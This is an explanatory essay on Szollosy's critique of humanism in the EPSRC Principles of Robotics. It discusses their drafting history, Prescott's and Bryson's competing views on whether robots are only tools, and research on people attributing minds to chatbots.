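# Michael Szollosy's critique of humanism in the EPSRC Principles of Robotics

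## The Principles of Robotics and the special issue that reviewed them

The EPSRC Principles of Robotics are five ethical rules for the people who design, sell and use robots, plus seven general messages to the robotics community. A group of experts drafted them in September 2010 at a meeting called by two British public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC). EPSRC put them online in 2011. In 2017 the journal *Connection Science* printed them for the first time, in a two-part special issue with commentaries from robotics, law, social science and the humanities. In one commentary, *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, Szollosy (2017) argued that the Principles had failed because their drafters began with a false and outdated idea of the human being, which he called humanism.

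That is a charge about assumptions, so it matters what the drafters wrote and what they were trying to do.

### The 2010 meeting

The meeting, held in a hotel in the New Forest, grew out of a discussion of robot ethics at EPSRC's Societal Issues Panel in November 2009. In *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, a blog post written from the meeting, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2010) reported that about 25 people attended, with a core from robotics and AI and other academics from fields including psychology, law, philosophy, performance and art history. Fourteen of those present later put their names to the text.

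The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of the fourteen, described the funders' fear of a public backlash in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), written for the fifth anniversary of the Principles. She says that EPSRC or some body above it worried that the British public would reject robotics as it had rejected genetically modified food, and told the participants that this would be a severe threat to the economy. She adds that the government was concerned about particular people who had been spreading fear of robots in the media.

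This recollection dates from more than five years later, but other evidence supports it. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, a blog post from the week of the meeting, the technology lawyer Lilian Edwards (2010) wrote that society would need a good deal of reassurance about robots to avoid the "moral panics and backlashes" that had met GM crops and the MMR vaccine. The drafters also included the comparison with GM food in the Principles' commentary on one of the seven messages.

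Bryson recalls that the research councils did not require a document, but that the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing a set of rules. Edwards had written three "laws for roboticists" on the back of an envelope, and she credits Winfield with the idea that the laws should apply to roboticists rather than robots. The group then reworked her draft. A small subgroup that included Winfield and Bryson contributed two more rules, on transparency and attribution.

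The group sent the principles to the British robotics community in February 2011 and presented them at a European robotics meeting in Sweden that April. When they reached the wider public in May, Winfield (2011), in *Revisiting Asimov*, called the wording "a negotiated compromise" and admitted not being entirely happy with some of the details.

### The five rules

*Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) is the version of record and reproduces the 2011 text with only minor corrections. Each rule has a "semi-legal" wording, a looser one for general readers, and a commentary.

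1. "Robots are multi-use tools." Nobody should design a robot "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", unless national security calls for it. For general readers: do not design robots as weapons, unless for national security.
2. "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Designers and operators should keep robots within existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, "as far as is practicable". For general readers: robots should comply with the law, and that includes privacy law.
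3. "Robots are products." Their makers should use design processes that "assure their safety and security". For general readers: a robot should be safe and secure, as any other product should.
4. "Robots are manufactured artefacts." Makers should not exploit vulnerable users by deceptive design, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". For general readers: do not use the illusion of emotions and intentions to exploit such people.
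5. "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed." For general readers: it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. The drafters had in mind something like the British register of car keepers. (Nobody has to register as the owner of a cat.)

Each of the first four rules opens with an ontological claim, a statement about what robots or humans are, followed by an instruction about what people should do. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, attacks the Principles for these claims. In the wording for general readers, the drafters left out two of them, that robots are tools and that only humans are responsible agents, and the practical instruction still makes sense without them.

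The wording about agents also changed. The draft on Edwards's envelope read "Humans are responsible for the actions of robots", which settles who takes the blame. The final version specifies which kind of being can be a responsible agent, meaning one who can be held to account for an action. In the commentary, the drafters apply this to both law and morals, and say that if a robot's actions break the law, responsibility always lies with one or more human beings. The final version gives critics more evidence than the draft does about the view of humans assumed in the Principles.

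The exception for national security was contentious from the start. Replying to a reader in 2011, Winfield called it the part he was least happy with. He explained it as a pragmatic compromise, because armed robots were already in use and roboticists with military projects might have rejected all five rules without it. Bryson gives a similar reason, saying the group came to think that the document would lose its influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false.

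None of this was meant as legislation. The drafters called the rules "a living document" for informing debate.

### The seven messages

The messages are about how roboticists should conduct themselves, and they focus largely on reputation. The group wants to encourage responsible research because robots could do society immense good. Bad practice by a few hurts everyone in the field, and in the commentary the drafters warn that roboticists could end up like GM scientists, of whom they wrote that "nothing they say in the press has any consequence". Roboticists should address obvious public concerns, show that they follow the best standards of practice, and contact the journalist when a press report is wrong.

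One of the two remaining messages is about whether there are limits to openness, which the group began to question when it considered what would happen if amateur hackers got hold of open-source software for robots. The other is that roboticists need experts from the social sciences, law, philosophy and the arts to understand the context and consequences of their work. Szollosy's later criticism came from one of these disciplines.

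### Correcting Asimov

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics first appeared in his 1942 short story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

Boden and colleagues started from these laws because the public knows them, and gave several reasons why the laws fail. No robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, people themselves get confused about what an instruction means, and Asimov's own plots depend on loopholes. The objection they thought most important was that the laws treat robots "as if they were people", when only the humans who design and use robots can be subject to a law.

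Bryson describes the first three Principles as corrections of Asimov's three laws, one for one. Asimov's first law forbids robots to injure people. According to Bryson, a robot cannot be the responsible party in a killing, so the rule has to apply to whoever would make it a tool for killing. The second law requires robots to obey orders, but obedience implies a moral agent who could have done otherwise, so the drafters asked instead that robots conform to ordinary law, as other technology does. The third law tells robots to protect themselves, but Bryson comments that "robots have no selves". The third Principle therefore concerns product safety, protecting people from badly made robots.

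Edwards's draft kept a trace of Asimov's self-protecting robot, as its rule on products allowed robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity". The final text omits this allowance. The drafters report that they removed a phrase securing the right of makers and owners to build in "self-defence", because they did not think a robot should ever be "armed" to protect itself.

In his post from the hotel, Winfield wrote that there can be no laws for robots because robots are not persons, "or at least not for the foreseeable future". The commentary on the rule about products has no such time limit: "Robots are simply not people." The difference hardly matters for a rule about the robots of 2010, but it becomes important if the rule is supposed to last. The reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether the Principles could last.

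### The 2016 workshop

On 4 April 2016 the AISB, Britain's learned society for AI research, held a workshop on the Principles at its annual convention in Sheffield. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017), the first editorial of the special issue, gives the main account of how the workshop came about. Tony Prescott, a Sheffield roboticist and psychologist, chaired the workshop and organised it with Winfield, Bryson, Madeleine de Cock Buning and Noel Sharkey. Two of the organisers had helped to write the Principles.

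The organisers put out an open call for commentaries and asked contributors to apply three tests to the Principles. The test of *validity* was whether they are correct as statements about robots, their developers and the relationship between robots and people, or are "ontologically flawed, inaccurate, out-dated, or misleading". The test of *sufficiency* was whether they cover all the important issues that regulating robots might raise. The test of *utility* was whether developers, users and lawmakers could use them in practice, or whether they were too vague or made too many exceptions, such as for robot weapons.

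So the call invited objections to the ontology of the Principles. Its examples under validity, though, were about what robots are: tools, products, and machines that should be transparent. The call did not include the question of whether the drafters had the right idea of a human being. Szollosy's essay applies the validity test to that idea.

The organisers accepted all fourteen submissions. According to the European Commission's advance notice, *Workshop on Principles of Robotics* (2016), they planned for each principle to have at least one speaker defending it and one opposing it, followed by open discussion. At the end, the participants voted on a list of proposed changes.

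### From workshop to journal

The fourteen commentaries appeared in draft in the workshop's proceedings. They were then peer reviewed, revised and in some cases expanded for volume 29 of *Connection Science*. Issue 29(2) has the text of the Principles, Bryson's explanation of them, the essays on their philosophical commitments and possible use in law, and a piece on robot weapons. Issue 29(3) has the essays on particular rules, from the second to the fifth, and a report of the meeting. The editors added only one commentary written after the workshop, by Noel Sharkey.

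The contributors wrote their essays at the same time, in response to the same call, and most of the essays are not replies to one another. Prescott and Bryson, for example, disagree about whether robots are only tools, but neither was necessarily answering the other. Similarly, if an essay does not mention Szollosy's argument, that does not mean its author accepted or rejected it.

Prescott and Szollosy wrote the first editorial after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election, and they draw a different lesson from the worry about GM food. Scientists can no longer assume, if they ever could, that their authority will convince a wary public, and agreement within a research community is not enough. Stories like *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* already shape how people think of robots, so researchers who want to change that are playing "a game of catch-up". In 2010 the hope had been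 largely to reassure people, whereas the editors wanted researchers to engage with the public and understand its concerns.

They also mention a proposal then before the European Parliament that might give some autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons". They note that participants at the Sheffield workshop had already hotly debated whether a robot could be more than a machine or tool. They do not argue against humanism in the editorial.

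### Szollosy and the meaning of humanism

The profile *Michael Szollosy*, on the robotics news site Robohub, describes Szollosy as a research fellow at Sheffield Robotics who studies robots in the cultural imagination and has a background in literary and cultural studies, with a focus on psychoanalytic theory. In Robohub's *Lessons from Brexit and learning to better communicate robotics research and innovation* (2016), he recalled that his first task in the field was to answer the question "Why are we afraid of robots?", because roboticists dreaded a repeat of the fight over "Frankenstein foods". The same fear had led to the Principles.

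Szollosy alone wrote the essay on humanism in 29(2) and *Rapporteur's report* (Szollosy, 2017), the account of the workshop that closes 29(3). He and Prescott edited the special issue together and co-wrote the editorial in 29(2) and a two-page editorial in 29(3) under the same title (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017). Both criticised the Principles, but with separate arguments, Prescott in his own essay on tools and Szollosy in his essay on humanism.

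In this debate, "humanism" means the view that there is one fixed human nature, rational and self-governing, which sets people apart from animals and machines. The word can also refer to the Renaissance revival of classical learning, or to an ethics that does without God. The Ethics Centre's *Ethics Explainer* identifies a belief in the "unique value, agency, and moral supremacy of human beings" as the common core of the many humanist movements. René Descartes gave a classic example in 1637. He argued that even if a machine looked and moved like a human body, people could still tell it from a human because it could never reply sensibly to whatever one said to it, as even the dullest person can. Animals failed the same test, so he concluded that only humans had reason.

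Posthumanism is the criticism of this view. Posthumanists hold that what counts as human varies and changes, partly through technology. The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter faults humanism for its "exclusivity". In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter writes that humanists define the human as different in its very being from animals and technological objects, although humans have become what they are through their entanglement with both. The best-known example of posthumanism is Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" of 1985. Haraway used the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, to represent how people now live and to attack the habit of dividing the world into pairs such as human and machine or nature and culture.

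Herbrechter distinguishes posthumanism from transhumanism, the project of overcoming human biological limits through technology. A transhumanist may accept the humanist picture of a rational, self-governing individual and want only to make that individual more powerful, whereas a posthumanist thinks the picture itself is wrong.

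## Szollosy's argument that the Principles assume a false idea of the human

Szollosy's objection to the Principles is posthumanist in this sense. He is not asking for rules that are kinder to robots. He thinks the drafters were wrong about people. The abstract of his ten-page essay gives the argument in three sentences, and this numbered version keeps to that abstract:

1. The Principles did not endure as a guide to research and development in robotics and AI.
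2. They did not endure because the people at the 2010 meeting began without an adequate understanding of what it means to be human.
3. The human beings whom the drafters wanted to serve either never existed in so simple a form, or will soon be extinct because of new technologies and the new ways of imagining social relations that follow from them.

Szollosy therefore concludes that any principles for robotics must be based on a more flexible conception of the human, and must recognise that human beings "are, and always will be, plural and contingent". "Plural" means that there are many ways of being human, none of them standard. "Contingent" means that what humans are depends on circumstances, such as their culture and technology, and could have been different.

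Someone could agree that the Principles did not last but blame something else, such as loose drafting or the exception for weapons. So Szollosy's argument depends mostly on his claims about why they did not last and about what human beings are.

### Did a mistake about humans cause the failure?

Szollosy attributes the false idea of the human to the people who wrote the Principles. They included academics from philosophy and performance, so at least some of them had probably come across criticism of humanism. The text they wrote is better evidence of what the Principles assume than what they may have thought.

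The Principles of Robotics never define the human, but they do commit to one part of humanism, the distinction between people and machines. This distinction appears in the rule that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and in the remark that robots are simply not people. Neither statement requires people to be all alike or particularly rational. The rule against deception even allows for differences between people by singling out vulnerable users.

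The case that the Principles assume a self-governing individual is stronger. Holding people responsible normally presupposes that they could have acted otherwise, and Bryson used this idea to explain why robots cannot obey orders in the moral sense. If humans are the only responsible agents, then humans are the ones who could have acted otherwise, so the Principles do contain a thin version of humanism.

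Even so, Szollosy needs to show that this idea made the Principles fail, because other documents with the same idea have done well. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, for example, describes all human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience", and governments and courts still appeal to it. Szollosy could use his third premise to reply that robotics is a special case, because it changes the human beings the rules are about.

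### The human who never existed and the human about to disappear

Herbrechter points out that "posthumanism" can mean either talk about the posthuman, whatever comes after the human being, or thinking that comes after humanism. Szollosy's third premise contains a claim of each kind, joined by an "or".

Szollosy claims that the simple human assumed by the Principles never existed. Part of the evidence for this would come from history and psychology. Hardly anyone would dispute that people have always varied in how well they reason and govern themselves, and have always depended on one another and on their tools. But Szollosy also needs evidence from the Principles that the rules go wrong unless people are as simple as humanists suppose. This is harder to show, because a rule can work well even when it relies on a simplified idea of a person. Courts, for example, judge careless drivers by what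 a "reasonable person" would have done, without assuming that everyone is reasonable.

Szollosy predicts that the human described in the Principles will soon be extinct, through technology or new ways of imagining social relations. Technology would have this effect if devices that change how people decide and act were used so widely that the old description no longer fit most people. Evidence of the effect of new ways of imagining social relations would appear in law, work, family life and how people describe themselves. Szollosy lists "post-capitalism" among the essay's keywords, so he probably had economic life in mind as well as technology.

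Szollosy wrote in 2017 that the change would come "soon", but writers sympathetic to posthumanism still put it in the future. His introduction to the "Perspectives" section of the *Handbook of Living Machines* (2018) is about how machines modelled on living things, or partly made of them, will transform personal life and society. In *Towards a critical posthumanist perspective on participatory design*, Prescott, Robillard and Murray (2024) predict that virtual reality, cognitive prostheses and brain–machine interfaces may shift the boundary between human and machine, "or even partially dissolve" it.

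The two claims also call for different repairs. If the simple human never existed, the Principles were wrong from the start, and the drafters would have to begin again. If that human is only now disappearing, they could revise the text as people change, which is what they had in mind when they called it a living document. The claims don't quite fit together, since something that never existed cannot die out. The most sympathetic reading is that people's belief in the simple human will die out, along with the habits and institutions that depend on it.

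Neither claim implies that a robot can be a responsible agent. In *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, the sociologist Simon Susen (2022) examines whether a "posthuman condition" has arisen in recent decades. He treats the challenge to humanist ideas of "the human" separately from the rejection of human exceptionalism, the belief that humans stand apart from other species. Szollosy's conclusion is about how humans differ among themselves and change over time, so a person could accept all of it and still think that only humans, not robots, can answer for what they do.

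### Fear of robots as fear of ourselves

Szollosy had already rejected a fixed human nature in his work on why robots frighten people. *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots* (Szollosy, 2016) explains the fear by projection, an idea from psychoanalysis. A person splits off part of the self, such as a violent fantasy, and imagines it in someone or something else, called a container. The person can then disown the violence but feels threatened by the container, because the violence now seems to come from it. Scapegoating works like this, and Szollosy's example is the racist's conviction that it is the others who are violent and out to get us.

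Szollosy thinks the robots of films and tabloids are containers too. People put their aggression into them, along with a worry about their own rationality, that science and industry have made them "soulless and mechanical". This would explain why film-makers keep showing a superior machine intelligence trying to wipe out humanity with two-legged gunmen, which must be one of the least efficient methods available. Szollosy argues that the robots look like us because they are us. In an earlier chapter, *Why are we afraid of robots?*, Szollosy (2015) called robots unsuitable containers, by which psychoanalysts mean things that cannot give a feeling back in a usable form, so that the anxiety grows.

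Szollosy rejects the Romantic picture of human nature as well as the rationalist one, because "our conceptions of ourselves are all constructed notions". He therefore does not conclude that people should recover a true, feeling human nature that reason has damaged.

If Szollosy is right that people are afraid of what humans are turning into, the Principles were never likely to reassure the public as the research councils hoped. The drafters explained that robots are tools and products, and that some human is always responsible for them, but knowing this would do little to ease that fear.

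Szollosy's evidence is a psychoanalytic reading of novels, films and headlines. He also offers projection as one of several compatible explanations for the fear of robots, alongside others such as fear of death and fear of being absorbed into a collective, so it is hard to say what finding would count against it. A survey could at least test whether people who feel that modern life is making them machine-like are also more afraid of robots.

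### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In 2017 Szollosy criticised another set of proposals on similar grounds. That January the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted by 17 to 2, with two abstentions, for a report that called on the European Commission to propose new rules on robots and AI. Mady Delvaux, who wrote the report, suggested a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The Irish Times' *EU report calls for European robotics agency* quotes the controversial phrase, "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations".

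According to the World Economic Forum's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a 'person'?* (2017), the report did not call for immediate legislation. One recommendation was to reduce creators' liability in proportion to their robots' autonomy if robots became more sophisticated, and to have compulsory no-fault insurance cover the shortfall.

Szollosy and Prescott organised a panel on the idea at a conference in Sheffield that July, and Szollosy gave the first paper. He describes the day in *Robots, AI, and the question of 'e-persons'* (Szollosy, 2017). He granted that the report might clarify some legal issues, but objected that it placed robots in a tradition running "from Frankenstein to Asimov" and so repeated very old and largely inaccurate ideas of both robots and human beings. He traced these ideas to the Enlightenment, when people began to use automatons to think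 about their changing relationship with technology. In his view, robots in the report were a proxy for "largely unspoken" debates about what it means to be human. He added that policy made in this way feeds the public's fears. The *Daily Mail* had covered the committee's vote with three pictures of the Terminator.

In both cases Szollosy grants the authors' good intentions and says they started from the wrong idea of the human. But the two documents point in different directions on the status of robots. The drafters of the Principles said that robots are simply not people, while the committee was willing to consider making some of them persons in law. Szollosy faults both, so his essay is not a plea for robot rights. (The committee's report was not consistent on the point either. One of the drafters of the Principles, in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, was pleased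 to find that its draft code of conduct also made humans, not robots, the responsible agents.)

This breadth is a problem for him as well. If the same old idea of the human can lead one group to rule out robot persons and another to propose them, it explains little about either set of rules. The proxy explanation also doesn't fit the passage on insurance, which concerns who pays when an autonomous machine hurts someone. Robert Gaizauskas, a computer scientist on the panel, pointed out that "human" and "person" are already different categories, as corporations show. Legislators could create an electronic person for insurance purposes without taking any view of human nature.

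Szollosy's argument about fiction is stronger. In *Robots were dreamt up 100 years ago*, which Engineers Ireland reprinted for the centenary of Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.*, he objected that the committee had started from Asimov's three laws and cited *R.U.R.* and *Frankenstein*. He called this "no way to start a serious conversation" about real robots. The drafters of the Principles also started from Asimov, but to explain why his laws fail. They and Szollosy agree that real robots need to be kept apart from imaginary ones.

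Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a lawyer at the European Trade Union Institute and another speaker, raised a worry about obsolete rules that does not depend on any theory of the human. She wanted a clear definition of "robot" but warned against too rigid a one, because the technology keeps changing. She said European law on nanotechnology already had static definitions that few people were happy with. She also warned that giving robots liability takes it away from the people behind them, and could let designers and corporations escape responsibility. According to Szollosy, the question of liability came up often and urgently in the discussion.

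### A person acting through a robot

Remote operation is a good test of the Principles because it blurs the line between person and machine. Szollosy has worked on it himself, as a co-investigator in a team that Prescott led. Science in Culture's *Cyberselves in Immersive Technologies* connects their project with the old fascination with projecting the self outside the body. The University of Sheffield's *Cyberselves* describes the research's original question as what happens to human beings as they spend more time in immersive digital environments. The research led to a company. The University of Sheffield's *Forget travel restrictions* explains that the company's app let people see what a small animal-like robot saw and steer it through a maze from a web browser.

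In a hypothetical case that is not Szollosy's, a woman who cannot move her arms or legs uses a brain implant to control a robot in her daughter's house, two hundred miles away. Software estimates from her brain signals what she wants to do and works out the robot's movements. The robot swings an arm and breaks a visitor's wrist. If humans, not robots, are responsible agents, who is responsible?

If she meant to hit the visitor, she is responsible. The robot was her tool, as a stick would have been, and neither the distance nor the implant changes that.

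If she meant to wave and the software misread the signals, the blame probably lies with the manufacturer or with whoever maintained the implant. The rule excludes the robot from blame but does not help to choose between the other two. The drafters left the rest to existing law and to their fifth rule, on legal responsibility. The rule still holds in this case, although its answer is incomplete.

Now suppose nobody can say what she meant. She and the software have been adapting to each other for two years. She starts movements without deciding on the details, and the software completes them from patterns in what she has done before. She was annoyed with the visitor and started a movement, and the software completed it. There may be no fact about whether she or the machine swung the arm. Paula Boddington (2017), another reviewer of the Principles, makes a similar point in *Commentary on safety,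 robots as products, and responsibility*, observing that a robot's exact task "within a complex system of agency may be hard to identify".

A court could still make somebody pay, because the law often assigns liability without settling whose intention lay behind an act, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake. But the drafters wanted their rule to cover moral responsibility too, and there they state only that some human is responsible, when perhaps nobody is. The rule works for liability, but it is inadequate as an account of who did what. This supports a modest version of Szollosy's criticism, because the drafters' picture of a person who decides and a tool that carries out the decision does not fit this case.

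The same woman's case is a bigger problem for the rule that robots are products. Suppose the manufacturer goes out of business and the robot stops working. If the robot is only a product, she has lost an expensive purchase, but if it has become one of the ways she acts in the world, her loss is closer to losing the use of a limb. What counts as harm here depends on what counts as part of the person, and the Principles give no guidance on that.

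### Rules that start from plural humans

Szollosy's abstract contains no draft of better rules, but recent posthumanist work on care technology gives some idea of what they might contain. Prescott and colleagues apply posthumanism to participatory design, the practice of designing assistive devices with the people who will use them. They find in some of this work an assumption that disabled people want to be closer to the norm, and they question it. They also object to equating dignity mainly with independence, because they think dignity depends on a person's relationships and changes with them. Designers who followed them would ask the woman in the example whether she wanted a robot with arms at all, and would not count it as a failure if she preferred to share control of it with her daughter.

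A plural idea of the human would change the safety rule most. In *Reading Robots*, an essay on real and fictional care robots, DeFalco (2025) discusses "affordance", a design term for what an object makes possible for a particular user. A chair affords sitting, but not to someone who cannot bend at the waist or knees, who might keep books on it instead. DeFalco criticises mainstream user-centred design for relying on predictable, normal bodies. The safety rule does not specify whose bodies designers should have in mind. A rule based on a plural idea of the human would require designers to specify this and to test the robot with people who differ.

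Prescott and colleagues are closer to the drafters of the Principles on deception than they appear. They do not regard human-like features as deceptive in themselves. They approve of such features when they promote interaction that people value, and disapprove when someone uses them to mislead on purpose. They also want a device to make clear what it can do and how it differs from a person. A robot companion that comforted a lonely man and made it plain that it was a robot could satisfy both groups.

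Posthumanists have least to offer on responsibility, the subject of the rule that looks most humanist. Prescott and colleagues say that a more distributed view of agency challenges traditional notions of choice and responsibility, but they do not say who should then answer for an injury. DeFalco draws on a feminist ethic of "response-ability", a readiness to respond without knowing in advance what will call for a response. That is a good quality in a designer, and it could become a duty to keep monitoring and repairing a robot long after the sale, but the visitor with the broken wrist would still not know whom to sue. If this ethic replaced the rule that humans are responsible, a manufacturer could argue that agency was spread across the whole network. Ponce Del Castillo feared that making robots electronic persons would allow a similar escape from responsibility. A plural rule would still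 have to list the people who must answer for harm, and would probably add to them.

Designers also don't have to become posthumanists to write such rules. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that people often associate participatory design with humanist values, such as inclusion and user empowerment, and the practice is at least half a century old. They also defend a disabled person's right to be a "differently embodied but equal citizen". A humanist would gladly endorse the word "equal", and could arrive at much the same rules on safety and design by asking enough different people what they needed from a robot.

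## Are robots only tools? Prescott's objection and Bryson's defence

Szollosy's colleague Tony Prescott has a different complaint, that the drafters were wrong about robots. In his commentary, he grants that most robots of 2017 were little more than tools, but objects that the drafters wrote as though robots could never be anything else. Prescott declared an interest as a director of a company developing companion and assistive robots. Joanna Bryson defends the Principles in the same issue.

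### From "multi-use tools" to "just tools"

Prescott begins with the ontological claims in the Principles. Some open the rules, and he collects others from the commentaries: that robots are "just tools" and "pieces of technology", that they are "simply not people", and that they can give only an "impression of real intelligence". Prescott added the word "only". Boden and colleagues wrote that a robot may sometimes give this impression, which can even be desirable. But they also wrote that robot intelligence is artificial and that users should have a way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, so his reading is fair.

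The claim that robots are multi-use tools is easy to accept. The rule about weapons relies on it, and the drafters compare robots to knives, which people use to spread butter or to stab someone. "Just tools" is a much stronger claim, because it means that robots cannot also belong to another category. A guide dog, for example, is not just a working animal, because it is also somebody's companion.

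Prescott suspects that the drafters slipped from a weaker claim about what most robots are now to a stronger one about what robots must essentially be. In fact they started with the stronger claim, writing in their introduction, before any of the rules, that robots are "simply tools of various kinds". This doesn't weaken his objection, because they treated the claim as obvious and gave no argument that it would stay true.

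Prescott's main example is the companion. A tool is an object that serves a function, whereas a companion is someone, usually a person or an animal, with whom one can have a reciprocal relationship and an emotional bond. Roboticists were already trying to build machines that would be both. The drafters discussed these machines as toys that might comfort people who cannot keep pets, which Prescott finds dismissive.

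Whether a lonely patient may have a robot companion could depend on what one thinks robots are. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that any use of a robot as a companion is deceptive, because robots can never be genuine social actors. If they are right, the rule against deceiving vulnerable users could prohibit robot companions for those users. The drafters had the narrower worry that a manufacturer might tell an owner who is attached to a robot that it has needs, and charge money to meet them.

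Prescott also objects to contrasting real psychological capacities with artificial ones. Scientists still dispute what emotion and intelligence are in humans, so he sees no reason to decide in advance that machines cannot have them. In 2026 AI systems write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, so "impression of real intelligence" is no longer a good description of what they do, whether or not they feel anything.

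### Seeing minds in moving shapes

The drafters wanted a robot's machine nature to be transparent, but Prescott doubts that this would make people see it as a tool. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of triangles and a circle. Viewers described the shapes as "animated beings, chiefly persons", although the film did nothing to disguise them. The Tamagotchi, a digital pet on a tiny screen, was almost as crudely drawn, yet it made people want to look after it.

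Prescott compares these viewers, who were not deceived, to a theatre audience, who suspend disbelief and care about the characters while knowing that they are watching actors. He explains this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can take several stances towards the same thing. Someone playing against a chess computer can expect it to fall if dropped (the physical stance), expect it to start when switched on (the design stance) and think that it wants to take the queen (the intentional stance). Later writers added a phenomenal stance, which attributes inner experience. A person can take more than one of these stances at once, and can have a real emotional response to a robot without believing that it has feelings like a human's.

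Bryson agrees with much of this. Some roboticists say they have to deceive people to comfort them, and she replies that this is a question for experiments. She expects deception to prove unnecessary, since people already become emotionally engaged with fictional characters and with objects that plainly have no mind. She concludes that designers can be honest without losing much, while Prescott takes the same point to mean that honesty will change less than the drafters hoped.

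### Four combinations

What a robot is and how people see it are separate questions, so Prescott puts them on the two axes of a table adapted from work by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues. This version has an example in each cell.

| | People see it as just a tool | People see it as having a mind |
|---|---|---|
| **It is just a tool** | A welding robot in a car factory | A robot dog whose owner mourns it |
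| **It has significant psychological capacities** | A robot that can suffer, which its makers treat as equipment | A future robot with a human-like mind, which people accept as a fellow being |

According to Prescott, the Principles assume that robots are just tools, as a welding robot is, and that people will see them that way unless a deceptive design misleads them. On this view, the ethical problems concern the duties of makers and users, and the risk of deception.

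The robot dog example comes from reports of Japanese owners mourning their Sony Aibos. Even if the machines feel nothing, such bonds raise questions about how to treat them, and Prescott mentions a South Korean proposal to make wilful damage to robots unlawful. He wants researchers to classify these bonds. Some may be like the attachment to a car or a phone, and others more like a relationship with a pet. A robot that can remember and talk about shared experiences might inspire something closer to a friendship.

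The idea of a suffering robot comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who warned that people could build one without realising it. Prescott argues that this could happen, though he does not say that it has. He relies partly on Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, which gives the critical role to integrating information, a process that does not require living tissue. But Tononi thinks that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran, so his theory supports Prescott's argument only for machines built differently. The debate about whether fish feel pain is better support, because if they do, consciousness does not require a brain as large or complex as a human's.

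If robots have minds and people recognise this, the problem is how to live together. Prescott includes in this case the fear that a superhuman AI might reverse the relationship of master and slave, and the hope that humans and advanced AIs could benefit each other. These are often the subjects people care about most when he talks to the public. He thinks that insisting robots are just tools will do little to reassure people and could sound condescending.

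The Principles do not fit neatly into one cell. The drafters foresaw that owners would become attached to robot toys, and Bryson reports that they were strikingly unanimous that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to identify with them. Their remedy was to inform owners about what the machine was, but they had no advice about what to do if an owner knew exactly what it was and mourned it anyway.

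### People who know they are talking to a machine

Chatbots have since let researchers study such people in large numbers. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) analysed answers from 410 American adults, recruited in July and August 2024 to match the population by age and gender. They told all participants that ChatGPT is an artificial intelligence chatbot. Participants then rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has" them), and also rated 20 specific mental states.

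About 43% chose the lowest possible rating for consciousness. The other 57% allowed at least some possibility of it, but the median rating was only 6, so many of them may have meant that they couldn't rule it out. Ratings differed much more sharply between kinds of mental state, averaging 59 for capacities such as planning and memory and 12 for feelings such as fear and pleasure. This fits Prescott's suggestion that people see robots as more than machines but less than humans.

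The participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed the advice more often, while those who attributed more feeling to it followed the advice slightly less often. Seeing a mind in a machine therefore does not always make people trust it too much.

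*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a survey of 1,736 people in Poland, found that 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. These ratings do not show whether people sincerely believed it was conscious. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) describes a range of attitudes from pretence through belief to delusion. Only pretence resembles the attitude of Prescott's theatre audience. If many users sincerely believe that a chatbot is conscious, Prescott is right that they see more than a tool, but his comparison with the theatre is too reassuring.

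A small experiment by Banks and Li (2026), *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, comes closer to testing the drafters' remedy. In it, 46 people talked for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jackie. Half had read that Jackie simulates warmth "without any mind or emotion behind it", and half that its warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion". Those who read the mindless description rated Jackie's potential for a sense of bonding and being in step 0.42 points lower on a seven-point scale. The descriptions made no significant difference to whether Jackie seemed able to inspire or fulfil people, or to whether they classified it as minded at the end. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but it gives little reason to expect that one honest notice will determine how people see a machine.

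Companions and tools also overlap more than they did in 2010. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Rainie and Husser surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for emotional or social purposes, and 31% of them considered their chatbot a friend (Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). The survey excluded people who use chatbots only for work or information, so the figure for all adults would be lower.

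### Neither living nor simply mechanical

Prescott suggests that the best word for the status of robots may be "liminal", meaning on a threshold. He takes the word from Minsoo Kang, a historian of automatons. Robots are not alive in quite the way organisms are, but they are not simply mechanical like traditional machines either. Prescott thinks this is why they both fascinate and frighten people.

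Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, describe something similar in conversations with AI. These systems seem too new for existing categories, yet are so familiar that people apply those categories anyway. A user can feel a strong connection with a human-like entity while knowing it is artificial.

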